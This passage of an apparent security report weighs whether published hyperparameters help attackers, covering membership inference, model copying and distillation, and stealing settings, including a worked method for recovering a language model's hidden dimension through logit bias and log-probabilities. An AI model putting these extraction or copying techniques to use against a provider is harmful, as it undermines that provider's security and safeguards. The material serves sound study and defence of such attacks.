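C is the number of candidate settings, T the number of tuning trials for each candidate, and N the number of models the attacker trains with each candidate to compare it with the target. In the paper's test, which used 20 tuning trials per candidate, 16 candidates and one model per candidate were enough. With 128 shadow models, the total is 320 + 0 + 127 = 447 models, about 3.5 times as many as the attacker would need if they knew the settings. The paper's discussion of limitations gives a higher estimate of at least 1,000 models instead of 256, nearly four times as many.

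Attackers send the target model the same number of queries whether or not they know its hyperparameters, so a query limit wouldn't make missing hyperparameters a bigger obstacle.

A fair comparison would let the attacker who knows the settings put the computing they saved by training 319 fewer models into a stronger attack. This probably wouldn't help them much. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, LiRA found 8.4% of members with 256 shadow models and also with 1,024. Knowing the learning rate and batch size therefore mainly saves the attacker computing.

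That saving is small if the models are small. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, and at that rate 319 more would take about 32 hours on one machine. If each model cost $10,000 to train, the attacker would save over $3 million but would still have to spend $1.28 million on the first 128. Hiding the settings would then stop only attackers with budgets between $1.28 million and about $4.5 million.

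### Does the architecture matter more?

When Pradhan and colleagues gave the shadow models a different architecture from the target, the attacks found nearly 93% fewer members at the same false-positive rate. An attack that would have found 10% of members with the right architecture would find less than 1% with the wrong one. Matching the target's losses still beat tuning for accuracy by 75%, but it didn't make up for the wrong architecture.

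The fall in the ResNet-34 test was only from 5% to 4%, probably because the wrong guesses there were close relatives of the target. A ResNet and a vision transformer process images in very different ways, and in the transfer-learning test the two had also learned different things before the developer adapted them. In transfer learning, naming the architecture often reveals which public model the developer started from, and that is much more informative than the number of layers.

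The 93% is still too high an estimate of what an attacker gains from disclosure, because it applies to an attacker who guessed wrong and tried nothing else. An attacker could include several architectures among the candidates, or infer the model family from the target's answers, as Oh and colleagues did.

Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Leaks*, tried something similar with simpler models. Their attack worked poorly when the shadow model was a different type from the target, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees) imitating a neural network. They then combined a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression into one shadow model. Against a neural network trained on shopping records, 88% of the records the combined attack flagged were members, and it found 85% of all members. A shadow model of the right type gave 86% for both. Against a random forest,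 the combined attack did somewhat worse, with 94% and 93% instead of 100% for both. No one has shown that this approach would recover most of the 93% loss for modern image models, but an attacker would have good reason to try it.

### Why earlier studies found that settings hardly mattered

Salem and colleagues also halved the shadow model's batch size, number of hidden units and regularisation (a penalty that helps stop a model fitting its training data much better than new data). On the shopping records, 86% of the records they flagged as members were members, and they found 83% of all members. The figures were 89% and 86% when the settings matched, and 82% and 80% when they doubled the settings.

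He, Li and colleagues (2022) found even smaller effects in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 128 and 100 epochs. When the shadow model had the same settings, the attack was right 85.0% of the time. They then changed the shadow model's settings one at a time, trying learning rates from 0.001 to 1, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and as few as 40 epochs. Accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%.

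Both studies used a simpler attack than LiRA. It trains a single shadow model, then trains a second model to tell members from non-members using the shadow model's three highest probabilities. The second model learns one rule for all records, roughly that models are more confident about data they were trained on, and this rule holds for models with many different settings. LiRA instead estimates how confident a model should be about each individual record, which depends much more on how the model was trained.

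The targets were also easy to attack. The models in the study by He and colleagues classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but averaged only 69% accuracy on new images, so even a crude rule could separate the two groups. Both studies judged the attack by its performance across all records, not by how many members it could identify at a very low false-positive rate. When Carlini and colleagues tested an older shadow-model attack on a better-trained CIFAR-10 model, its average accuracy was 59.6%, close to LiRA's 63.8%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found only 0.3% of members, compared with 8.4% for LiRA.

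An attacker hardly needs the settings to do better than chance on average. Identifying particular people with confidence requires good shadow models, and building those takes either the real settings or a way to match them.

In some cases, the attacker can get matching settings without seeing them. Salem and colleagues attacked models on a Google service that trained a model automatically from a customer's data and didn't let the customer choose the model's type or settings. They used the same service to train their shadow model. On the shopping records, 90% of the records they flagged as members were members, and they found 89% of all members.

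### What the developer chooses

The developer's choice of settings can affect the risk much more than whether they publish them. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) used an attacker who could approximate the target's architecture and hyperparameters. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, LiRA found 10.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. More data augmentation and stronger measures against overfitting reduced this to 2.7%. Adding transfer learning reduced it to 0.5%, while the model's accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

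The attacker's positive results also became less reliable. Jebreel and colleagues set the decision threshold using only the shadow models, since a real attacker wouldn't know which of the target's scores belonged to members. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate was often higher. For the model with stronger measures against overfitting, if 1% of the candidate records were members, only about 67% of the records the attacker flagged would be members, and this share varied widely between targets.

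Published hyperparameters might help an attacker choose which model to attack. If a developer used little data augmentation and trained for a long time, an attacker could reasonably expect the model to leak more training data than most. Knowing this doesn't make any single attack stronger, but it could save the attacker from wasting effort on well-protected models.

### When the hyperparameter itself leaks information

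Developers usually choose hyperparameters by training several models and keeping the settings that work best. If they do this with private data, the chosen settings depend on that data, and publishing them can reveal something about it even if the model stays secret.

In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) constructed an example in which a hyperparameter reveals information about the training data. They trained a simple classifier to separate two groups of points, 40 points in total. Its one hyperparameter, α, controlled how heavily the training penalised points on the wrong side of the boundary. With the original data, increasing α made the classifier less accurate. When they added eight copies of an unusual point to one group, the best value of α became about 8. Someone who knew roughly what the other data looked like could infer from a published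 α of 8 that the training data included the unusual points.

This proves that such a leak is possible, but the example is extreme. The eight copies made up a sixth of the enlarged dataset, and one unusual record among thousands would rarely change the best setting. A hyperparameter also can't reveal much information. If a developer picks one of 20 possible values, publishing the choice reveals at most 4.3 bits. But one bit is enough to reveal whether someone was in the data, so the leak could still matter for a very unusual person in a small dataset.

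Differential privacy can limit this kind of leak. It is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data has little effect on what an algorithm releases. An algorithm M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible outputs:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. To train a neural network with this guarantee, developers usually limit the size of each example's gradient and add random noise before updating the weights.

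The guarantee also limits membership inference. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. This holds even if the attacker knows every hyperparameter, because the limit doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. At ε = 8, with the same δ and false-positive rate, the limit rises to 99.97%. In practice, though, Pradhan and colleagues found that ε = 8 was enough to defend against every version of LiRA they tried.

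But the guarantee for one training run doesn't cover the runs that the developer used for tuning. If each of 20 runs has ε = 1, the simplest calculation gives a total of 20. Papernot and Steinke proved that a developer can get a much lower total by making the number of runs random and releasing only the best result. With a suitable distribution for the number of runs, the total is 2, which covers both the model and its hyperparameters. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, point out that such methods still raise ε considerably and need a lot of computing. Their method reduces both the increase in ε and the computing by tuning on a random part of the data and extrapolating the best settings to the whole.

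Pradhan and colleagues tested whether tuning on private data causes a detectable leak when the developer releases the model but not the hyperparameters. They tuned some models on the training data and others on separate data from the same source, then attacked both. In one set of tests, they made 90 comparisons across different models, attacks, privacy levels and false-positive rates. The models tuned on their own training data were significantly more vulnerable in three comparisons, none of which involved a model with differential privacy. Chance alone could produce four or five such results, and none of the three remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

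The correction was conservative, so a small leak could have gone undetected. The experiment also doesn't settle whether publishing the tuned values is safe, because the attacker never saw them. A developer who wants to publish them can avoid the problem by tuning on data that isn't private.

### Reconstructing data from training updates

Some organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each one trains on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the weights. An attacker who sees these changes can try to work out which records produced them, and knowing some of the hyperparameters makes this easier.

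The spam filter from earlier started with w = 3 and b = 0, and one training step on one email changed them to 3.4 and 0.2. The change in w is the change in b multiplied by the number of links, so the attacker can divide 0.4 by 0.2 to learn that the email had two links, without knowing the learning rate. If they also know that the learning rate was 0.1, they can work out that the prediction was 1 too low, and therefore that the person gave the email a score of 7.

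An attacker who knows the batch size knows how many records to look for. Suppose a batch contains one email with one link and another with three, and the model's prediction is 1 too low for each. The average update would be the same as for the single email with two links, so an attacker who assumed a batch size of one would reconstruct a two-link email that didn't exist.

If an organisation takes several local steps before sharing its update, each step after the first starts from weights the previous one changed. The attacker then has to simulate the whole sequence, which requires the learning rate and the number of steps, or good guesses at both.

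Whoever coordinates the training usually sets these hyperparameters and receives the updates, so they already have what they need. Publication would mainly help an outsider who had intercepted the updates. If the developer releases only the finished model, the public can't see individual updates, so knowing the batch size doesn't make this attack possible.

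## Do published hyperparameters help someone copy a model?

Someone can copy a model without stealing its weights either by following the developer's training recipe to train a new model from scratch, or by sending the model many inputs and training a new one on its answers. Hyperparameters are part of the recipe, so publishing them should help with retraining. They are less obviously useful to someone who can learn the model's behaviour from its answers.

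Neither route reproduces the original weights. Even with the same recipe, two training runs normally start from different random numbers and end with different weights. The copier has white-box access to the copy but not to the original. They can use the copy's gradients to prepare an attack, but using it against the original is a transfer attack.

### The replication of GPT-2

The best-known case of retraining is from 2019. PromptRiskDB's *GPT-2 Model Replication* reproduces the record of it from ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. OpenAI feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to impersonate others or write spam and misleading news, so it first released a smaller version with a technical description and planned to release the rest in stages. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters but not the largest, which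 had 1.5 billion.

That month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, described how two master's students at Brown University, with no experience in language modelling, had trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version:

1. They took the code for Grover, another group's language model, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They kept Grover's hyperparameters almost unchanged.
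2. They split the text into tokens (words or parts of words) with a tool that OpenAI had released alongside its small models.
3. They rebuilt the training data. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, but it had published little about how it cleaned them. The students removed Wikipedia pages, near-duplicates, text that wasn't in English and documents shorter than 128 tokens.
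4. They trained the model with cloud computing worth about $50,000, which Google provided.

The new model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the test datasets. The students published its weights, arguing that many other people could build a similar model and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reproduces the case study's conclusion that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have replicated GPT-2 before defenders were ready. That conclusion is fair, but the case is weak evidence against publishing training settings, because the students got theirs from Grover. They also knew the general design, since OpenAI had released smaller GPT-2 models. They lacked the dataset and the rules for cleaning it, but managed without either.

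ATLAS recommends limiting the release of technical information about a model and its training data, according to PromptRiskDB, and lists the GPT-2 replication as a case study of the technique this is meant to prevent. Withholding the data probably slowed the students down, but keeping the learning rate secret would have made little difference.

Retraining GPT-2 has since become very cheap. Willison (2024) reported that the programmer Andrej Karpathy's code could train the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20. This is weak evidence that someone could cheaply copy a leading model today, because that takes far more data and computing power.

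### What a modern recipe is worth

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian company Yandex, gives some idea of how much each part of a modern recipe contributes. It describes a language model with 80 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The report gives the number of layers, the hidden dimension, and the learning rate and batch size for every stage of training.

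Yandex trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. It started with an older data mixture, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next architecture and a baseline set of training settings, then replaced these one at a time:

| Configuration | Average benchmark score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.03% | – |
| New data | 66.95% | 3.92 points |
| New data and architecture | 68.61% | 1.66 points |
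| New data, architecture and training settings | 69.12% | 0.51 points |

The new training settings account for about 8% of the total improvement and the data for 64%. The half-point average includes a 3.3-point rise in mathematics and drops of about one point each in programming and reasoning. Some of this could be chance, since there was only one model per configuration. The order of the changes may also matter.

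The half point presumably measures the difference from sensible baseline settings rather than bad ones. That makes it more relevant to disclosure, because a competent copier who couldn't see Yandex's settings would also start with sensible ones.

The data would be much harder to replace. Yandex selected web pages from the index of its own search engine and filtered them with a series of classifiers. Someone copying the model with every number in the report would still need comparable text and enough computing power to train on 17.5 trillion tokens.

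Some hyperparameters are also risky to copy without the rest of the training recipe. When Yandex first tried the learning rate it had calculated, the model's loss suddenly jumped. Yandex eventually fixed this by adding a penalty that stopped some of the values inside the network from growing too large. Someone who copied the learning rate but not the penalty might have had the same failure, at great expense.

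The architecture is more useful to competitors. Yandex started from Alibaba's design and also adopted Kimi Delta Attention, an attention mechanism from the Chinese company Moonshot. (Attention is the part of the network that lets it use earlier words when predicting the next one.) In trials on smaller models, switching to this mechanism improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points. Publishing an architecture can help a rival build a better model, although Yandex built a new model rather than a copy of Moonshot's.

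### Predicting good settings

Someone retraining a model needs settings that work well for the new model, which don't have to be the ones the original developer used. A published rule that predicts good settings is therefore a substitute for the developer's own numbers. Membership inference is different because the attacker needs to match the target model's settings.

One approach is to tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one, but this often fails with ordinary training methods. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten as the network's width grew from 256 to 8,192. The paper addresses this with maximal update parametrisation, which adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate to the network's width so that training changes every layer by a similar amount in small and large networks.

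With the common optimiser Adam, for example, the learning rate for the hidden layers is proportional to 1/width. If 0.001 works best at a width of 256, then at a width of 8,192 the developer uses 0.001 × 256/8,192, or about 0.00003, for those layers.

"Tensor Programs V" tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning cost only 7% as much as the full training run. If a full run costs $10 million, hiding the settings would add about $700,000 to a copier's bill, which would rarely stop anyone who could afford the first $10 million. However, settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, don't reliably carry over from small models to large ones.

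A copier can avoid even that cost by using a formula. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models with different settings, which took nearly a million hours of GPU time. They fitted these rules to the results:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors, and D is the number of training tokens. The batch size is also in tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million. Li and colleagues tested this case by training 120 models with different combinations of learning rate and batch size, and the formulas' settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest they found. The settings from a formula that OpenAI researchers published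 in 2020 came within 1%. Even a 1% lower loss can be worth paying for, because reducing a large model's loss takes a lot of extra computing.

The copier doesn't need to know the target's exact shape to use these formulas. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the width and other features of a 430-million-parameter model, and the best settings stayed within a narrow range. Many nearby combinations worked almost as well as the best one. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) also finds, from theory, many near-optimal ways to scale the learning rate, batch size and momentum together.

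The formulas are less reliable for much larger models. For Yandex's model, which has 80 billion parameters and was trained on 17.5 trillion tokens, they give a learning rate of about 0.00035 and a batch size of 21 million tokens. Yandex used 0.00082 and 33 million. The optimiser probably explains part of the difference, since Yandex used the newer Muon and Li and colleagues used a version of Adam. But Yandex also tried a formula that another developer had published for Muon, and after a rough adjustment it gave a learning rate of only 0.00032.

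It isn't clear how much such an error would hurt the model's performance. In one of Yandex's tests, halving the batch size and lowering the learning rate by about 30% changed the average score by less than half a point. Getting the learning rate wrong by more than a factor of two could be worse. Yandex's own estimate of the best learning rate had a standard deviation of 0.00021, so even the developer didn't know the exact value.

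A copier should also take the learning rate and batch size from the same rule. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the best learning rate falls as the amount of data grows if the batch size stays the same. In the formulas by Li and colleagues, the best learning rate rises with the amount of data because the batch size grows too.

### Training a copy on the target's answers

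The second kind of copier doesn't need the target model's hyperparameters. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, considered an attacker who doesn't know an image classifier's architecture, hyperparameters or training data, or even what its output categories mean. The attacker takes a public model already trained to recognise ordinary photographs, sends the target a large set of unrelated images, and trains the public model to reproduce the probabilities the target returns.

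They copied four classifiers this way, using up to 60,000 images for each. When the attacker picked images at random from public collections, the copies were 81% to 96% as accurate as the originals. One of the originals identified 200 bird species with 76.5% accuracy. Its copy reached 68.0%, although the attacker's images included hardly any of those species.

Orekondy and colleagues then tested whether the copy has to share the target's architecture. They tried to copy a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, each with seven architectures ranging from the small AlexNet to the much larger ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161. A ResNet-34 copied the VGG-16 about as well as a VGG-16 copied the ResNet-34. For both targets, larger networks generally made better copies. An attacker who learned that the target was a small network would do better to ignore this and use a large one, so disclosing the architecture adds almost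 nothing here.

They also copied a commercial service that analysed faces. The copies were 76% to 82% as accurate as the service, and the queries cost $30. Copies built on ResNet-34 and the larger ResNet-101 gave similar results, so even the size of the copy mattered little for this task.

Architecture may still matter in some cases, because the targets in the main experiments started from public pretrained models, as the copies did. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) retested the method under the same assumption that the attacker knew nothing about the target's architecture or hyperparameters. A later survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports that copies with a different architecture performed well if both models had started from pretrained networks. A good public model to start from may therefore matter more than matching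 the target.

Researchers still make the same assumption about what the attacker knows. *D-ADD* (2025) defines black-box model stealing as copying a model's function without knowing its weights, architecture or training data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets and another attack that relies only on the target's answers. These studies don't measure how much knowing the hyperparameters would help, but the attacks work without them.

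Knowing an inference setting such as temperature could help a copier a little. Suppose a language model gives two possible next words probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, it would choose the more likely word about 94% of the time. A copier who saw only the chosen words and didn't know the temperature would train a copy that was too confident. Knowing the temperature lets them correct for this, but many services already let customers set it.

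### Large-scale copying in 2026

Companies call this kind of copying distillation, which is also a legitimate way to make a smaller version of one's own model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it to copy abilities from its Claude models. According to Anthropic, they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had over 13 million of those exchanges, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

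The companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave it examples for training its own models. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to guide further training. Anthropic doesn't mention hyperparameters in its account. Claude is a closed model, and Anthropic hasn't published its training settings, so the companies had to work without them.

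In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation. They said that six named Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that this had made the companies' own models cheaper and quicker to develop.

One of the six is StepFun, where most of the researchers behind *Predictable Scale* worked. If the accusation is right, StepFun collected other models' answers even though it had already published a formula for good training settings. It probably had the learning rates it needed but too few good training examples.

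Restricting what copiers can collect seems to work better than withholding settings they don't need. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic's earlier defences included detecting suspicious patterns of use, checking accounts more carefully and sharing information with other companies.

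### When a commercial loss becomes a security loss

If a rival copies a bird classifier and sells it for less, the developer loses money but nobody is in more danger. The same is true if a competitor reads about a better architecture and uses it. A developer may have good reasons to keep such things private, but they are commercial.

A copy becomes a security problem if someone uses it to attack the original. In 2020, according to PromptRiskDB, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, copied machine translation services using only their public interfaces. They used the copy to prepare altered sentences that made Google Translate and Systran change particular words, produce vulgar language or leave out sentences. The copy was close to the best commercial quality, but an attacker may not need one that good. *D-ADD* notes that copies made to prepare adversarial examples tend to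 be much less accurate than copies made to replace the target, because the attacker only needs to know roughly where the target's answers change.

The copy can also be dangerous in itself, even if nobody attacks Claude. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. If the copy lacks those safeguards, the harm depends on whether it has acquired the dangerous abilities and whether its users could have got the same help from another model.

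If a developer withholds a model because people might misuse it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, publishing the full training recipe would help someone get around that decision by retraining the model. The learning rate and batch size would help least, because a copier can predict them or find them by tuning a small model. The training data and any unpublished methods that gave the model its dangerous abilities would be much harder to replace.

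## Can attackers work out hyperparameters that are not published?

Attackers can sometimes work out a hyperparameter even if the developer leaves it out of every paper and configuration file. Some settings leave a trace in the finished weights. Others limit what a model's answers can look like, or affect how long a chip takes to compute them. If an attacker can recover a setting from such traces with little work, publishing it saves them only that work.

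Oh et al. inferred hyperparameters from a model's answers, and Zhang et al. inferred them from published charts. Both methods only pick the most likely option from a list, but an attacker with the right access can sometimes get a hyperparameter's exact value.

### Calculating a setting from the weights

Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how to calculate the regularisation strength, λ. This hyperparameter controls how heavily training penalises large weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise:

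loss on the training data + λ × penalty

At the minimum, the gradient of this total is zero, because otherwise a small change to the weights would lower the total. Someone who has the weights and the training data can calculate every part of the gradient except λ, which leaves an equation with one unknown.

Ridge regression, which penalises the square of each weight, is a simple case. Suppose a model predicts y = w × x and its training data consists of two points, (1, 2) and (2, 3). Training minimises:

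(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

w = 8 / (5 + λ)

Without a penalty, w would be 1.6. An attacker who sees that w is 1 can work out that 5 + λ equals 8, so λ is 3.

A real model has many weights, and each gives an equation for the same λ. The equations rarely agree perfectly, because training usually stops near the minimum rather than at it, so Wang and Gong used the value that fits them all best. They tested the method on six datasets, with values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. For regression models, the estimates were within 0.01% of the true value. They were also accurate for several kinds of classifier and for small neural networks.

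To do this, the attacker must know the training data and the algorithm, and must have the weights or be able to steal them. Few outsiders know all that, but a customer of a machine-learning service might. The customer uploads their own data, and the service chooses λ by a proprietary method and doesn't disclose the value.

Wang and Gong tried to work out the hyperparameter λ for a model they trained on Amazon's machine-learning service with half of a dataset of about 45,000 bank records. A separate company's tool had chosen λ. Amazon didn't reveal the model's weights, so Wang and Gong first worked them out from the model's answers to 200 queries.

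| What the customer does | Cost | Accuracy lost, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Tunes λ and trains on all the data | $1.02 | – |
| Tunes λ and trains on 15% of the data | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Tunes λ on 3% of the data, steals it, then trains on all the data | $0.16 | 0.92% |

The theft saved 86 cents. It would save more on a larger job, and it made the whole process about 8 and 15 times faster in two simulations. The service's loss is commercial, because the customer avoids paying for tuning but gains nothing that would help them fool anyone's model. They would also have no reason to attempt membership inference, since they supplied the training data.

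A service can make the calculation less accurate by rounding the weights it reports. In the example above, suppose λ is 2.6, so that w is about 1.05. If the service rounds this to 1.1, the attacker calculates λ as 2.27, which is 13% too low. In Wang and Gong's tests, rounding weights to one decimal place reduced the models' performance by less than 2%.

How well rounding protects λ depends on the penalty. For ridge regression, the attacker has to divide by the weights, which are often small, so rounding can cause large errors. For LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, the attacker divides only by 1 or −1, and the error stayed below about 0.1% even with rounding to one decimal place.

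This method can't recover the learning rate or batch size, because neither appears in the equation. It also fails if the attacker doesn't know the algorithm. Wang and Gong point out that two algorithms with different values of λ could produce identical weights, in which case no calculation could tell them apart. Developers also often stop training large neural networks well short of a minimum. The equation would then be only roughly true, and the error in λ could be large.

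### Counting a language model's dimensions

An attacker can find a language model's hidden dimension without its weights or training data. They need its logits, the raw scores that the model gives every token in its vocabulary before it turns the scores into probabilities. The model calculates the logits by multiplying an internal vector, whose length is the hidden dimension, by its final matrix of weights. The vector is much shorter than the list of logits, which restricts the lists the model can produce.

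Suppose a toy model has four tokens, A to D, and a hidden dimension of two. Its last step turns the internal vector (h₁, h₂) into a logit of h₁ for A, h₂ for B, h₁ + h₂ for C and h₁ − h₂ for D.

| Prompt | Internal vector (hidden from the attacker) | Logits for A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| 3 | (4, 7) | 4, 7, 11, −3 |

The third list of logits is the first plus twice the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, whatever the prompt, because the model has only two numbers to build it from. The attacker can keep sending prompts until every new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists needed before that happens is the hidden dimension. A real model works the same way, with perhaps 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of a few thousand.

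In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack on commercial models. Computers round their numbers, so a real list is never an exact combination of earlier ones. The attack therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The variation drops almost to zero after a certain number of directions, and that number is the hidden dimension.

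The researchers first tested the attack on six downloadable models whose hidden dimensions were already public. For five of them, the result was within one of the correct number. For GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768, because at normal numerical precision the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same logits can also reveal whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Most language models use one of these to rescale the internal vector just before the last step. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's values, which removes one dimension, but it then usually adds a learned constant that hides the loss. The attacker can cancel this constant by subtracting the average list of logits from every list. The number of dimensions counted from the logits then falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm and stays the same if it uses RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues detected LayerNorm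 in two OpenAI models this way.

### Getting the logits out of a commercial service

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned a full list of logits. But OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of particular tokens, for example to stop the model using a certain word. An attacker could combine these two features to reconstruct the full list.

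The attacker adds a large bias, B, to an unlikely token, which pushes it into the top five. They then compare it with a reference token that was already there:

logit of token − logit of reference = log-probability of token − log-probability of reference − B

Suppose B is 10, and the service returns log-probabilities of −1 for the unlikely token and −3 for the reference. Subtracting the reference's log-probability and B from the unlikely token's log-probability gives −1 + 3 − 10 = −8, so the unlikely token's true logit is 8 below the reference's. Each query can measure four tokens this way. The attacker needs to measure only slightly more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions, not the whole vocabulary.

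With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values were exactly right. The researchers also recovered the weights of the last layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, up to an unknown transformation that can't be determined from the models' answers. They estimated that doing the same for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it, to keep those weights secure. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

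### The number OpenAI asked researchers to withhold

OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the hidden dimension of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they agreed. They did publish the hidden dimensions of three other models, judging that this would do no harm because OpenAI had since retired them.

Another team, which had found the same weakness independently, did publish an estimate. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The variation among them dropped off between 4,600 and 4,650 directions. The team treated this as an upper limit, because faulty answers would add directions that the model doesn't have. They guessed that the true number was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose a power of two.

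The upper limit is much better supported than the guess of 4,096. OpenAI doesn't always follow the tradition of using a power of two, since the value for babbage-002 is 1,536. In the team's example, it would take 504 faulty answers, about one in every 12 collected, to make a hidden dimension of 4,096 look like 4,600. The team also suggested that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, as other models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 do, but this depends on the guess being right.

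The withheld number would probably have been of little use to an attacker. Before OpenAI changed its interface, anyone who knew the method could have worked it out for $200 to $800. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the number wouldn't let a competitor recover the weights of the last step or improve their own model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences even from knowing those weights, though they thought this might improve other attacks in future. The number is a clue to the model's size, which could interest a rival trying to estimate OpenAI's running costs.

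### What the interfaces still reveal

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. They recommended, as one defence, stopping customers from using a bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same query. That makes the attack about ten times as expensive, which would raise the $800 in the table to around $8,000.

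Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack either. An attacker can keep raising a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias required reveals the logit. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Finlayson and colleagues add that an attacker who has collected enough full lists needs far fewer queries, because they can measure a few thousand tokens in each new answer and calculate the rest. The attacker could also publish the lists for other people to use.

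Removing the bias feature would be more effective. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists without it. But customers have legitimate uses for the feature, such as blocking particular words or steering the model's style. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve some of those uses. They also showed that a developer could mislead the attacker by adding fake dimensions filled with random noise. In their example, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768.

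*What do your logits know?* (2026) tested what someone could learn from a model's top 20 logits, about as much as a standard interface exposes. A predictor trained on 100 examples could use them to infer details of the input that the user hadn't asked about, with better accuracy than chance. This is a privacy problem, but the details concerned the input, not the model's hyperparameters.

Twenty logits per answer also aren't enough for the counting method, which needs logits for the same few thousand tokens for every prompt. To find the hidden dimension of a current closed model, an attacker would therefore need a service that still accepts a logit bias or offers another feature that can be used the same way. Carlini and colleagues suggested that unrestricted control over temperature might be such a feature.

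Finlayson and colleagues would prefer providers to leave the logits accessible, because blocking the attack also blocks checks that customers could run. The set of logit lists that a model can produce is unique to that model, so it works as a signature. Customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly changed the model, or whether a company was selling someone else's open model as its own.

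### Reading the architecture from the hardware

An attacker who can get close to the computer may be able to use side channels instead of the model's answers. Side channels are physical by-products of computing, such as the time it takes, the power it uses or the radio waves it gives off. According to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), researchers first used them in the 1990s to extract secrets from devices such as smartcards.

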